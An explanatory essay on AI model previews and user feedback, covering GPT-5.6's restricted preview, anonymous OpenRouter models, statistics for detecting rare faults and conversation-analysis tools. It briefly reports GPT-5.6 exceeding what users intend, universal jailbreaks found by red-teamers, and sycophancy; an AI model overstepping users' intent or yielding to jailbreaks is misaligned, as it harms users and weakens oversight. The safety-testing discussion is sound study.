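*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (The News International, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had cleared the model and that OpenAI said on 7 July it was widening the preview worldwide. General release followed on 9 July. The restricted stage had lasted eleven days, including the Independence Day holiday.

OpenAI's release documents say little about what the partners found. The launch post, *GPT-5.6* (2026), credits partners and expert organisations with testing the defences and helping to strengthen them, but doesn't list any resulting changes. The updated safety report, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), says the cybersecurity safeguards on Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It also says the safeguards can hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable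 model. Because the comparison is with earlier models, it doesn't show whether the safeguards became stricter or looser during the preview.

The card's chapter on safeguards also doesn't report how often the system wrongly blocked the partners, or whether it did so less often by the end of the preview. These figures matter because reducing unnecessary blocks was a stated aim of the preview. The chapter does report how much dangerous material the monitoring catches in a set of difficult test cases, which for cybersecurity was 81.6% in the June card and 80.6% in July. But a system could catch more dangerous material while also wrongly blocking more people. The retry option suggests that OpenAI still expected a good number of wrongful blocks at launch.

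The July card gives much more detail about outsiders who tried to break the safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. AISI, the UK government's testing body, also tested the safeguards. In every round it found universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the defences for many different forbidden requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to close the specific gaps, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

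AISI and the private testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary partners would have had little reason to spend hours attacking the system, and they would have made slower progress without that access. OpenAI learned about weak safeguards from people whose job was to attack them, and a customer preview can't replace that kind of testing.

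The July card repeats the June warning that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what its users intend more often than GPT-5.5 does. Thirteen days is very little time to retrain a model, so a preview this short is better suited to adjusting filters and settings.

The launch post also quotes early testers, including Cursor and Lovable, which build products on models like these. Lovable says GPT-5.6 finished tasks in about 25% fewer steps than its predecessor. That figure may well be right, but OpenAI chose which comments to publish, and companies that want access to future previews have a reason not to criticize the model publicly. Partners' private feedback to OpenAI would be better evidence of the model's faults.

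### Anonymous previews on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a service that passes programmers' requests on to models from many companies. It also hosts "stealth" models, its term for previews offered under invented names without identifying the company that made them. Anyone with an account can try one free for a limited time.

Quasar Alpha appeared on 3 April 2025, and OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) calls it the first model that all the service's users could try before its public release. The announcement described a model for coding that could take in a million tokens, the fragments of words that models read. OpenRouter asked for comments in a discussion thread to help its partner improve the model, and warned that both companies would have a record of every prompt and reply.

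The partner was OpenAI, according to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), which quotes a member of OpenRouter's staff. OpenRouter had about a day to remove clues to the model's origin. It disguised the error messages, which each company words differently, and replaced the identifying codes attached to each reply, because OpenAI's begin with a recognisable string of letters.

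The disguise worked on casual users, but more expert ones recognised the model as OpenAI's from how it split text into tokens and the format of its tool calls. OpenRouter had expected this and thought the disguise was good enough for a two-week trial.

More anonymous previews followed, including Pony Alpha and Hunter Alpha in early 2026. Ox Alpha came out on 20 August 2026 and was free for a week. The technology site tbreak reported that its unnamed provider said it could handle 100 trillion tokens a day. The site also reported that Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, which was buying OpenRouter, had called the model "very impressive".

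OpenRouter's model listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), now identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai. People first guessed correctly that it belonged to Z.ai's GLM family. Then a researcher analysed how it divided text into tokens, matched it to Microsoft's models and ruled out the leading Chinese developers. One technology site that had leaned towards GLM also shifted towards Microsoft.

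### Does hiding the maker give fairer feedback?

Releasing a preview anonymously lets people judge the model only by its answers, as in a blind wine tasting. If they know who made it, people who admire the company may excuse the model's mistakes, and people who dislike the company may look for them. Anonymity should help a little-known developer most, since many people would never try its model under the developer's name.

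Users' guesses on OpenRouter about who made a model weaken this argument considerably. Technical experts were the ones who recognised Quasar Alpha's maker. They probably also write the most useful reports, so the developer would get its most useful feedback from testers who know whose model it is. Wrong guesses can also be a problem, as with Ox Alpha. Someone convinced that a model comes from Microsoft will judge it with Microsoft in mind, even if another company made it.

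A developer could check how much testers' guesses about who made the model affect their ratings by asking who they think made it and how sure they are, then comparing the ratings from each group. Medical researchers similarly ask patients whether they think they received the drug or the placebo. A better test would randomly choose which testers see the maker's name. On OpenRouter everyone saw the same anonymous listing, so these previews can't show whether hiding the name made the feedback fairer.

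Anonymity also attracts people who mainly want to identify the model, and free access attracts others with different purposes. One user sent Ox Alpha about 10,000 prompts and published the results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, as *Ox Alpha - 10k*, a dataset for training other models on Ox Alpha's answers. In Z.ai's logs, this would look like 10,000 requests on a variety of subjects, even though the user wanted the answers only as training data. A developer should remove bulk traffic like this before drawing conclusions about what people want.

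Companies have reasons to hide their names besides getting fairer feedback. Roo Code's post emphasizes controlling when the public announcement happens. The company can also drop the invented name and say nothing if the model does badly. These reasons seem at least as strong to me.

### Who keeps the conversations

Ox Alpha's provider retained prompts and replies but did not use them for training, according to OpenRouter's listing, which resolves conflicting reports about retention. The listing shown during the preview, when Z.ai was still anonymous, gave the same terms. A promise not to train on conversations does not rule out other uses, such as having staff read them to look for faults. The listing refers users to separate terms for those uses.

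The current terms are in OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026). OpenRouter updated them on 14 September, after Ox Alpha had appeared, so its first users may have accepted different terms. The agreement explicitly gives people free use of the model in return for their content. Each listing must show whether the provider intends to train on that content. If the provider does, it keeps the full conversations.

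The developer has good reason to want these records, because a complaint that "it broke my program" is almost useless without the conversation that led up to it. But programmers can easily reveal more than they intend. A coding agent opens files by itself, so a request to fix one failing test might send the developer a dozen files, including one with the password to a customer database.

Consent is harder still when the provider is anonymous. A company might let its staff share code with some developers but not others, perhaps because of the country they operate in. Nobody using Ox Alpha in August could check whether such a rule allowed its developer. Users who accept the terms may also be sharing other people's information. OpenRouter's agreement makes them responsible for getting any permission they need and forbids them from submitting health, financial or other sensitive data.

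To address these concerns, OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a scrambled code and says its contracts will forbid providers to work out who anyone is. This offers some protection, but it doesn't remove names or passwords from the text itself, and the agreement states that personal data in a prompt will reach the provider. OpenRouter also advises people who don't want to contribute to training not to use the models. Firms with valuable private code will therefore stay away, so the developer will see fewer of the large, old and untidy programs that such firms depend on.

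The agreement bars users from publishing "confidential technical information" about a stealth model's performance but doesn't explain what counts as confidential, so a cautious programmer who discovers a serious fault might keep quiet. A developer that wants fault reports should say explicitly that people may publish them.

OpenAI says it is working with its business customers on privacy-preserving ways to detect misuse and on safety controls that customers operate themselves. If these work, companies could take part in a preview without handing over every conversation. The developer would then depend more on what those companies chose to report.

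Preview users may also have weaker rights if the model changes. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, a business customer can end its contract if an update materially reduces what the service does, but not if the update affects a feature offered as a beta or for evaluation. OpenRouter can remove a stealth model without notice. These terms are reasonable for an experiment, as long as nobody uses the preview model in a product that must keep working.

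### Who gets in early

Early access is valuable, so the choice of testers is also a question of fairness. A company that receives a better coding model two weeks before its rivals can adapt its product first. Security teams without access have to wait while others use the model to find and repair weaknesses.

The GPT-5.6 preview also reached some prominent individuals. ndurner's *GPT 5.6 release* lists Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, among those with access. People like Mollick can describe a model's behaviour clearly to a large audience. They have years of practice with such models, so they may get good results where a beginner would give up.

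In *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one programmer asked how to get early access without being famous or working for a Fortune 500 company. The programmer argued that their software's unusual design could test models in ways that other work did not. Another participant replied that the invited partners were the sort of customers who have their own account representative.

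There is a good argument for unequal access when a model is dangerous. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and choosing users by lottery would have defeated that purpose. The argument is much weaker for faults such as wordiness, poor Polish or needless mentions of goblins, because a large software company is no better placed than anyone else to notice them.

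When people complained about access, OpenAI replied that it wanted a broad release and considered the restriction temporary. For a preview without such security concerns, a developer could do more with little extra effort by reserving some places for applicants drawn at random, with extra places for languages and occupations that its partners don't cover. The programmer on the forum would then have had a chance of getting in, and OpenAI might have heard about faults that its largest customers never encounter.

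## How much use is needed to see a rare fault

Even with well-chosen testers, rare faults take a great deal of use to appear. They are worth finding because a final release may have many users. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that at this scale, a one-in-a-million event can happen thousands of times a day.

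Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a fraction *r* of the users who meet it report it. The chance that one conversation leads to a report is *pr*, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *pr*. If the conversations are independent, the chance that *n* of them produce no report at all is (1 − *pr*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ

When *pr* is tiny, (1 − *pr*)ⁿ is almost exactly e^(−*npr*). For a 95% chance of a report, this has to fall to 0.05, which happens when *npr* is about 3. So the developer needs about 3/(*pr*) conversations.

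Take a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations and that 1 in 100 of the affected users report.

| Conversations | Expected faults | Chance that the fault occurs at all | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% | 3% |
| 1 million | 100 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 3 million | 300 | nearly 100% | 95% |

If a fault occurs in an average of one in 10,000 conversations, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks drawn from the same kind of use has only a 9.5% chance of triggering it. In a preview with a million conversations, about 100 users would encounter the fault. If each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the developer could expect one report and would have a 37% chance of getting none.

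A single report is also easy to ignore. If the team investigates only after three people have described the same problem, it needs about 6.3 million conversations for a 95% chance of getting three reports.

The report rate of 1 in 100 is an assumption, and the true figure will depend on the fault. Users will probably report a deleted file far more often than a slightly wrong date.

### Searching the logs

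A developer that keeps the conversations can use a program or a grading model to search them for the fault instead of waiting for complaints, which removes *r* from the formula. If the search catches every case, the developer needs about 3/*p* conversations, or 30,000 in the example instead of 3 million. If it catches 80% of cases, the developer needs 37,500. The search also lets the developer measure *r* for that fault by comparing how many users met it with how many reported it.

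False alarms are a bigger problem than missed cases. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. In a million conversations it would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and 80 real faults, so somebody would have to read 13 or 14 flagged conversations to find each real fault. The raw count of flags would also make the fault look almost eleven times as common as it is. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) handles this kind of error by comparing the failure rate measured by an imperfect judge with a corrected threshold, to limit the risk of certifying an unreliable model.

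Training a detector requires examples of the fault, which are scarce because the fault is rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an event with probability 1 in 10,000 turns up about once in 10,000 ordinary attempts, so collecting enough cases to train a model to predict it is already difficult.

A detector for one fault won't help find faults that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, but it needs more than one case to detect them. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The audit found none in about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4's real use. On that assumption, the team could rule out new kinds that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies, allowing for up to ten such kinds and a 5% overall risk of error. If the audit could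 reliably detect a new kind from a single case, the same sample would have ruled out misbehaviour nearly four times as rare.

### When conversations are not independent

The formula treats a million conversations as a million separate chances to find the fault. The real number may be far lower, because the same people come back and tend to ask for similar things. Suppose 20,000 people hold 50 conversations each, and the fault affects 1 in 10,000 people but appears in every conversation they have. The fault still appears in an average of 1 in 10,000 conversations, but the preview will include about two affected people. If each of them decides once whether to report the problem, the chance of a report is about 2% instead of 63%. In this case the developer should use the number of people in the formula instead of the number of conversations.

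Faults in language models seem to cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in simple maths problems. In one problem, about a juggler's coloured balls, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b made about 82% of its mistakes when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Two other models had similar weak spots on other problems. Someone whose work often involved a number that triggered such a fault would see it repeatedly, while most users would never see it.

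A fault that affects only one language or tool is harder to find when that language or tool is underrepresented in the preview. For example, a fault might spoil 1 in 100 conversations in Polish and none in any other language. If 1% of conversations after the final release are in Polish, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, as before. But if only 0.1% of the preview's conversations are in Polish, the developer needs 30 million conversations instead of 3 million, and if none are, the preview can't expose the fault however large it is. Since 30,000 conversations in Polish would give the same 95% chance of a report, recruiting a modest number of Polish speakers is much cheaper than enlarging the whole preview. The same applies to a fault in one tool.

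The length of a preview can matter more than the number of people using it. If a fault appears only after a month of regular use, such as a growing emotional dependence on the model, it won't appear during an eleven-day preview like that of GPT-5.6. To find such a fault, giving 10,000 people access for two months is better than giving a million people access for a week.

### What it means if nobody reports a fault

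Surgeons face a similar question when an operation has not yet caused a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, describe a simple rule for this case. If none of *n* patients has had a complication, the upper 95% confidence limit on the complication rate is 3/*n*, as long as *n* is above 30. After 300 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. If it were any higher, more than 95% of such series of 300 operations would include at least one complication.

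For a preview, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of reports, and the developer has to divide it by *r*, the share of affected users who report the fault, to get the limit on the rate of faults. With no reports in a million conversations and *r* at 1 in 100, the fault could still occur in up to 3 in 10,000 conversations, which would mean 300 affected users, none of whom reported it. If only 1 in 1,000 affected users report the fault, the limit rises to 3 in 1,000. If users can't notice the fault at all, the lack of reports is no evidence about it.

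A developer can also calculate how much a lack of reports should change its estimate of how often a fault occurs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this for safety tests. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time. After 520 harmless answers in a row, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. So a clean test of this size provides good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

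The same reasoning applies to the fault in the first example. If the team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the fault, a million conversations without a report should lower that to 27%, and 3 million should lower it to about 5%. These figures still depend on the guess about *r* and on the preview's users being similar to later users.

### Comparing approval ratings

In an A/B test, the developer asks users of the old and new models to rate answers and compares the approval rates. This can pick up a small change that affects many people, even if nobody describes the fault, but it takes more ratings than one might expect.

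Suppose 70% of rated answers from the old model get a thumbs-up, and the developer wants to notice if the new model's rate is 69%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference in either direction when there is none (a two-sided test at 5%), and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one-point difference (80% power). The usual formula for the number of ratings in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.31) / 0.01² ≈ 33,000

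The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If users rate only 1 answer in 100, each group has to receive about 3.3 million answers. The number of ratings needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting a drop of half a point therefore takes about four times as many ratings, and detecting a drop of five points takes only about 1,400 per group.

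If each person rates five answers, and the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.2, the developer needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many ratings as it would if they were all independent, or roughly 60,000 per group.

Approval ratings are nearly useless for finding rare faults. If 1 in 10,000 answers has a fault that always earns a thumbs-down, approval falls from 70% to 69.993%, and detecting that drop would take about 670 million ratings per group. Even when approval clearly drops, somebody still has to read conversations to find out whether the new model is ruder, slower or worse at arithmetic. Users even like some faults, as the A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

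### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

Developers can sometimes estimate how often a fault will occur before they see it. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, described the best-known method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). It uses the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. A thousand requests might all get safe answers on the first try, but one might have a 1 in 50 chance of a harmful answer and another a 1 in a billion chance. These probabilities show how close the model came to failing.

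The method first estimates this probability for every test request and keeps the ten highest. It converts each one to a score, −log(−log *p*), where *p* is now the probability for that single request. It then plots the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. According to statistical theory, the top end of such a plot should often be close to a straight line. Extending the line from a test of 1,000 requests gives a forecast for the worst request among, say, 100,000.

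Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, they came that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some errors must have been much larger. The forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than too high, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was too low 72% of the time.

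Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. Measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples for every request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

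They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. One version of a question about spreading xenophobia had about a 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, while a reworded version with much the same meaning had a 28% chance. This is a good reason to run a preview, where thousands of people phrase things in their own way, and to be wary of forecasts based on a few carefully written requests.

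Liu and colleagues don't change the model. They generate many answers at once, pausing at intervals to drop some of the ordinary ones and copy those that seem to be heading towards the fault. They give each copy a smaller weight, so the estimate is right on average. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which developers have but most outsiders don't.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's replies. The method breaks one tiny probability into a chain of larger ones, much as three successive 1 in 10 chances make 1 in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 replies to estimate how often models ramble on or repeat themselves. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often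 the behaviour occurs in real use.

An estimate of zero can also be wrong. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that some methods return exactly zero for the rarest events because their search never finds an input that triggers them. In their tests on very small models, the best method depended on whether they treated underestimates as worse than overestimates. A developer worried about a catastrophe may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

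All these methods require the developer to specify the behaviour in advance, so they can't replace users who notice something unexpected. But a preview can supply the requests on which a forecast is based. Jones and colleagues' method assumes that the test requests resemble later use, so they suggest taking them from past conversations or a small beta test. They didn't test what happens when that assumption fails, and their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

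Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show why the assumption matters in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If 1 prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to fail, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but 10 billion real prompts will contain about 100. The highest scores in the test then come from a different kind of request, and the line through them gives too low an estimate. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, for all eleven models they tried it underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

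They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. In an artificial game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a median factor of only 3.3 for one small model.

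## Collecting the feedback and reading it

The developer learns about a preview's faults from two kinds of user feedback. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, a choice between two answers or a written report. *Implicit feedback* is a judgement the developer infers from a user's behaviour, such as correcting the model, rephrasing a request or leaving. Explicit feedback is usually clearer, but there is far less of it.

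### What users tell the developer on purpose

Anyone using the product can rate an answer with one click. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the click doesn't show what. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users rate answers, and warns that asking too often can make people less satisfied. Ratings can also favour agreeable answers, which becomes a bigger problem if the developer uses the ratings as a reward signal.

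In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two answers to the same request and picks one. This can reveal a small difference between an old and a new model that separate ratings would miss. It can't reveal a fault that both answers share, and choosing the better of two bad answers still counts as a win for one model. People also choose based on what they can see in a few seconds, so an error deep in a long answer may not affect the result.

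Written reports are the most useful signal for a fault nobody expected, because users can describe it in their own words. The reports come mostly from people who are skilled, annoyed or both. These users are usually better at describing what happened than at explaining it. A programmer who writes that "the model got dumber" has noticed a real change, but the cause could be a setting in the product that runs the model.

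Interviews with partners can explain why a fault matters. A partner might mention that its staff now check every total by hand, which no log would show. But a developer can interview only a few people, and they tend to remember the latest or most dramatic failure, so it helps to compare their answers with how they actually used the model. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their responses with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude.

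Public forums reach people the developer can't otherwise hear from, including those who run downloaded weights on their own computers. But posts influence each other. After one popular complaint about a model mentioning goblins, thousands of people will start noticing goblins, and the number of posts will rise even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Screenshots also tend to leave out earlier messages and custom instructions that may have produced a strange answer.

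### What users reveal by how they behave

Users correct the model or rephrase a request because they want to finish their task, and many of them would never press a rating button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied these follow-up messages in a coding assistant used by Google's own programmers. Over nine weeks, 372 programmers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated only about 200 answers, or 0.6%. The study used a language model to infer from each follow-up message how the programmer felt about the previous answer. The model labelled about 7% of all messages negative and 1% positive, which gave 13 times as many signals as the ratings.

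The labels contained a good deal of error. Pasted error messages looked like anger, so the researchers separated the programmer's own words from the pasted text. In a sample checked by hand, the labels matched human judgement 75% of the time overall, 85% for negative messages and 75% for messages labelled neutral. If that sample was typical, the tool missed nearly three times as many expressions of feeling as it correctly identified.

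Researchers find much more feedback when they define it more broadly. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, counted any message in which the user rephrased a request, pointed out an error, asked for something missing or praised the answer. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Most of these conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, which probably raised the figure. The figure also depends on the broad definition, which includes requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" that a user could send without being annoyed.

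Finding this feedback automatically was much harder. When Liu, Zhang and Choi gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models should do better, but people don't always agree on the right answer. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports a study in which people judged the quality of chatbot interactions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

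Even when everyone agrees that a message is a correction or a compliment, its meaning can be unclear. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that some users praised a model because it had gone along with a harmful request. Corrections don't always point to a fault. Stanford researchers who studied conversations with Claude found that friction often helped people clarify what they wanted, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

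Everyone who uses the product supplies usage data, such as how long they stay, how often they return and whether they regenerate an answer. But someone who leaves after one reply may have given up or got what they needed. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten messages and neutral ones about four, so a team that treats long conversations as a sign of success could mistake frustration for enthusiasm. Programmers who sounded happier were slightly more likely to come back the next month (a correlation of 0.15). Search companies learn a lot from which links people click, but chatbots offer few links and people seldom click them.

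Error logs record timeouts, crashes, failed tool calls and replies that stop halfway, along with the time and the server, without users having to report them. This makes logs the best source for technical faults, but they are nearly useless for other failures, such as a fluent answer with an invented quotation, which produces no error message. Logs can also make problems look worse than they are, because an agent may fail at a tool call, try again and finish the job without the user noticing.

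### Following one complaint

Suppose a preview has produced 500,000 conversations. In one, a tenant asks the model to shorten a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, and the model changes the date of the breakdown from 3 March to 13 March. She replies, "No, the 3rd. Mr Nowak will say I told him too late." This example is invented, but a developer could handle a real complaint the same way.

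The first step is to remove personal data. Software replaces the landlord's name and the address with neutral labels. If it also replaces every date with the same label, the two versions of the letter will look identical and the record will no longer show the fault. Numbered labels, such as DATE 1 and DATE 2, would hide the actual dates but still show that they differ.

A model then reads the conversation and writes a short record of what the user asked for, what the preview model did and what the user objected to. The record should keep the objection separate from the evidence for it, because users can be wrong. Nam and colleagues point out that people can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with a plausible one that contains a subtle mistake. In this case the log contains both letters, so a program can confirm that the date changed.

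The next step is to group similar complaints. Software turns each record into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups records with similar numbers. If the records describe the topic of each complaint, the tenant's complaint will be grouped with other disputes with landlords. If they describe the fault, it will be grouped with complaints from people whose exam date was changed or whose shortened CV showed a job ending a year early. The second grouping, which contains 40 complaints in this example, is the one that helps a developer.

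The team can't tell from these 40 complaints how often the fault occurs. To estimate this, it identifies 60,000 requests to shorten a text, picks 2,000 at random and has a program compare the dates in the original and shortened versions. The program finds a changed date in 30 of them, or 1.5%, which suggests about 900 cases in the whole preview. With a sample this size, the true number could reasonably be between 600 and 1,300. Running the same requests through the previous model would show whether the fault is new.

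A person has to judge severity, because a wrong date on a party invitation causes less trouble than one in a legal letter. Somebody reads the 30 cases and estimates that the typical user would lose about an hour sorting out the mistake. The team can then compare this fault with others from the same preview.

| Fault | Complaints | Estimated cases | Typical cost of one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers too long | 1,200 | 50,000 | 30 seconds |
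| Dates changed in shortened texts | 40 | 900 | 1 hour |
| Wrong dose of a medicine | 2 | 30 | Possible serious injury |

The wrong dose should rank first, since saving many people half a minute can't make up for poisoning one of them. The changed dates should come second, because users lost about 900 hours to them in total and only about 420 to the long answers, even though wordiness drew 30 times as many complaints.

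Complaints are a poor measure of harm. Users can easily see that an answer is too long, but a tenant who trusts a short letter written by the model will send it without checking the date, and so won't report that the date is wrong. A fault in a popular feature also attracts more complaints than an equally serious fault in one that few people use. Some users are less able or willing to complain, for example because the feedback form is in a language they don't read well. The number of complaints is still useful for deciding where to look for failures.

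### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

A program can easily check a sample for changed dates, but finding faults that nobody has named usually means reading conversations, which may be private and far too numerous. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation by answering a question such as what the user wanted. Clio groups the summaries by their embeddings, and another model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts see only these groups, arranged from broad categories to narrow ones.

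To protect privacy, Clio instructs the summarising model to leave out personal information, drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and uses a final model to remove group descriptions that still contain private details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. These protections also remove useful detail. The summarising prompt, which *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces, forbids all proper nouns, so a summary could mention a coding mistake without naming the software library that the model keeps getting wrong.

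To measure Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. People who checked 200 real conversations judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The mistakes were mostly in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the topics. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

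Anthropic used Clio to watch for unexpected problems after it launched a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Clio also helped it find harmless conversations that its safety filters had wrongly flagged, including ones about CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. In a preview meant to reveal wrongful blocks, like GPT-5.6's, a developer could search for them this way without waiting for partners to complain. Anthropic has also used the tool on a preview, to study expressions of emotion in outside organisations' use of Claude Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's *Clio*, a summary of the company's own safety report.

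Clio is designed to leave out groups below a minimum size, so it would miss a problem that appears in only a few conversations, such as the two complaints about medicine doses. Anthropic switches off this limit for safety investigations and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each use it to study about 250,000 conversations. The teams never saw the conversations. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could check the originals. The teams had first tried their questions on the public WildChat collection, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations because Claude's users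 ask for different things.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives advice that applies to anyone using a model to search for faults. A model told to find a problem in every conversation will do so, so the question needs an option for "nothing notable". Descriptions of conversation groups also tend to exaggerate, and a model that merely agreed with a user may appear under "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so group size is an unreliable measure of how common a fault is. Anthropic recommends counting with a fixed set of categories and using the groups to understand what each category contains. It also warns that the accuracy figures from 2024 cover only topics, so they don't show how well the system judges a model's behaviour, which is what a developer running a preview most wants to know.

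The privacy protections have limits too. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the 2026 results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using a local copy of Clio, that an attacker who plants conversations in the data can sometimes make the results reveal another user's private details. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical.

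*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The system, developed at Google, satisfies *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the results. Adding or removing a conversation can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it was, plus a small allowance δ. The developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values protect people better. Urania adds random noise to the size of each group and to the counts of keywords from a limited list. A model then describes each group from its most common keywords, without seeing any conversation. The tenant's complaint might be reduced to "letter" and "date", so this approach is better for finding broad trends than for diagnosing a fault.

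### Could a model replace the users?

If a model can read and group complaints, it might also find the faults by itself, and the developer would hardly need users. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether users add anything that a model can't work out from the conversation.

The researchers started with 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and good answers to them from OpenAI's model o3. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all. Each version had one planted error: a swapped cause and effect, a missing crucial detail, a wrong name or number, or a reversed logical condition. Gemini also wrote short, casual feedback such as a user might type. In a hand check of 64 answers, 92% of the planted errors worked as intended. The researchers also tried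 creative writing, but only 59% of those errors worked, so they left it out of the main results.

The experiment's real feedback came from public collections of English conversations with a language model. It consisted of messages in which users repeated a request, pointed out an error or questioned an answer. Gemini 3 Flash then removed objections that wouldn't apply to other users, such as one from a person who asked for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentioned that it should be vegan. The model kept 47.9% of the messages, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them. The experiment used 1,000 of the remaining cases.

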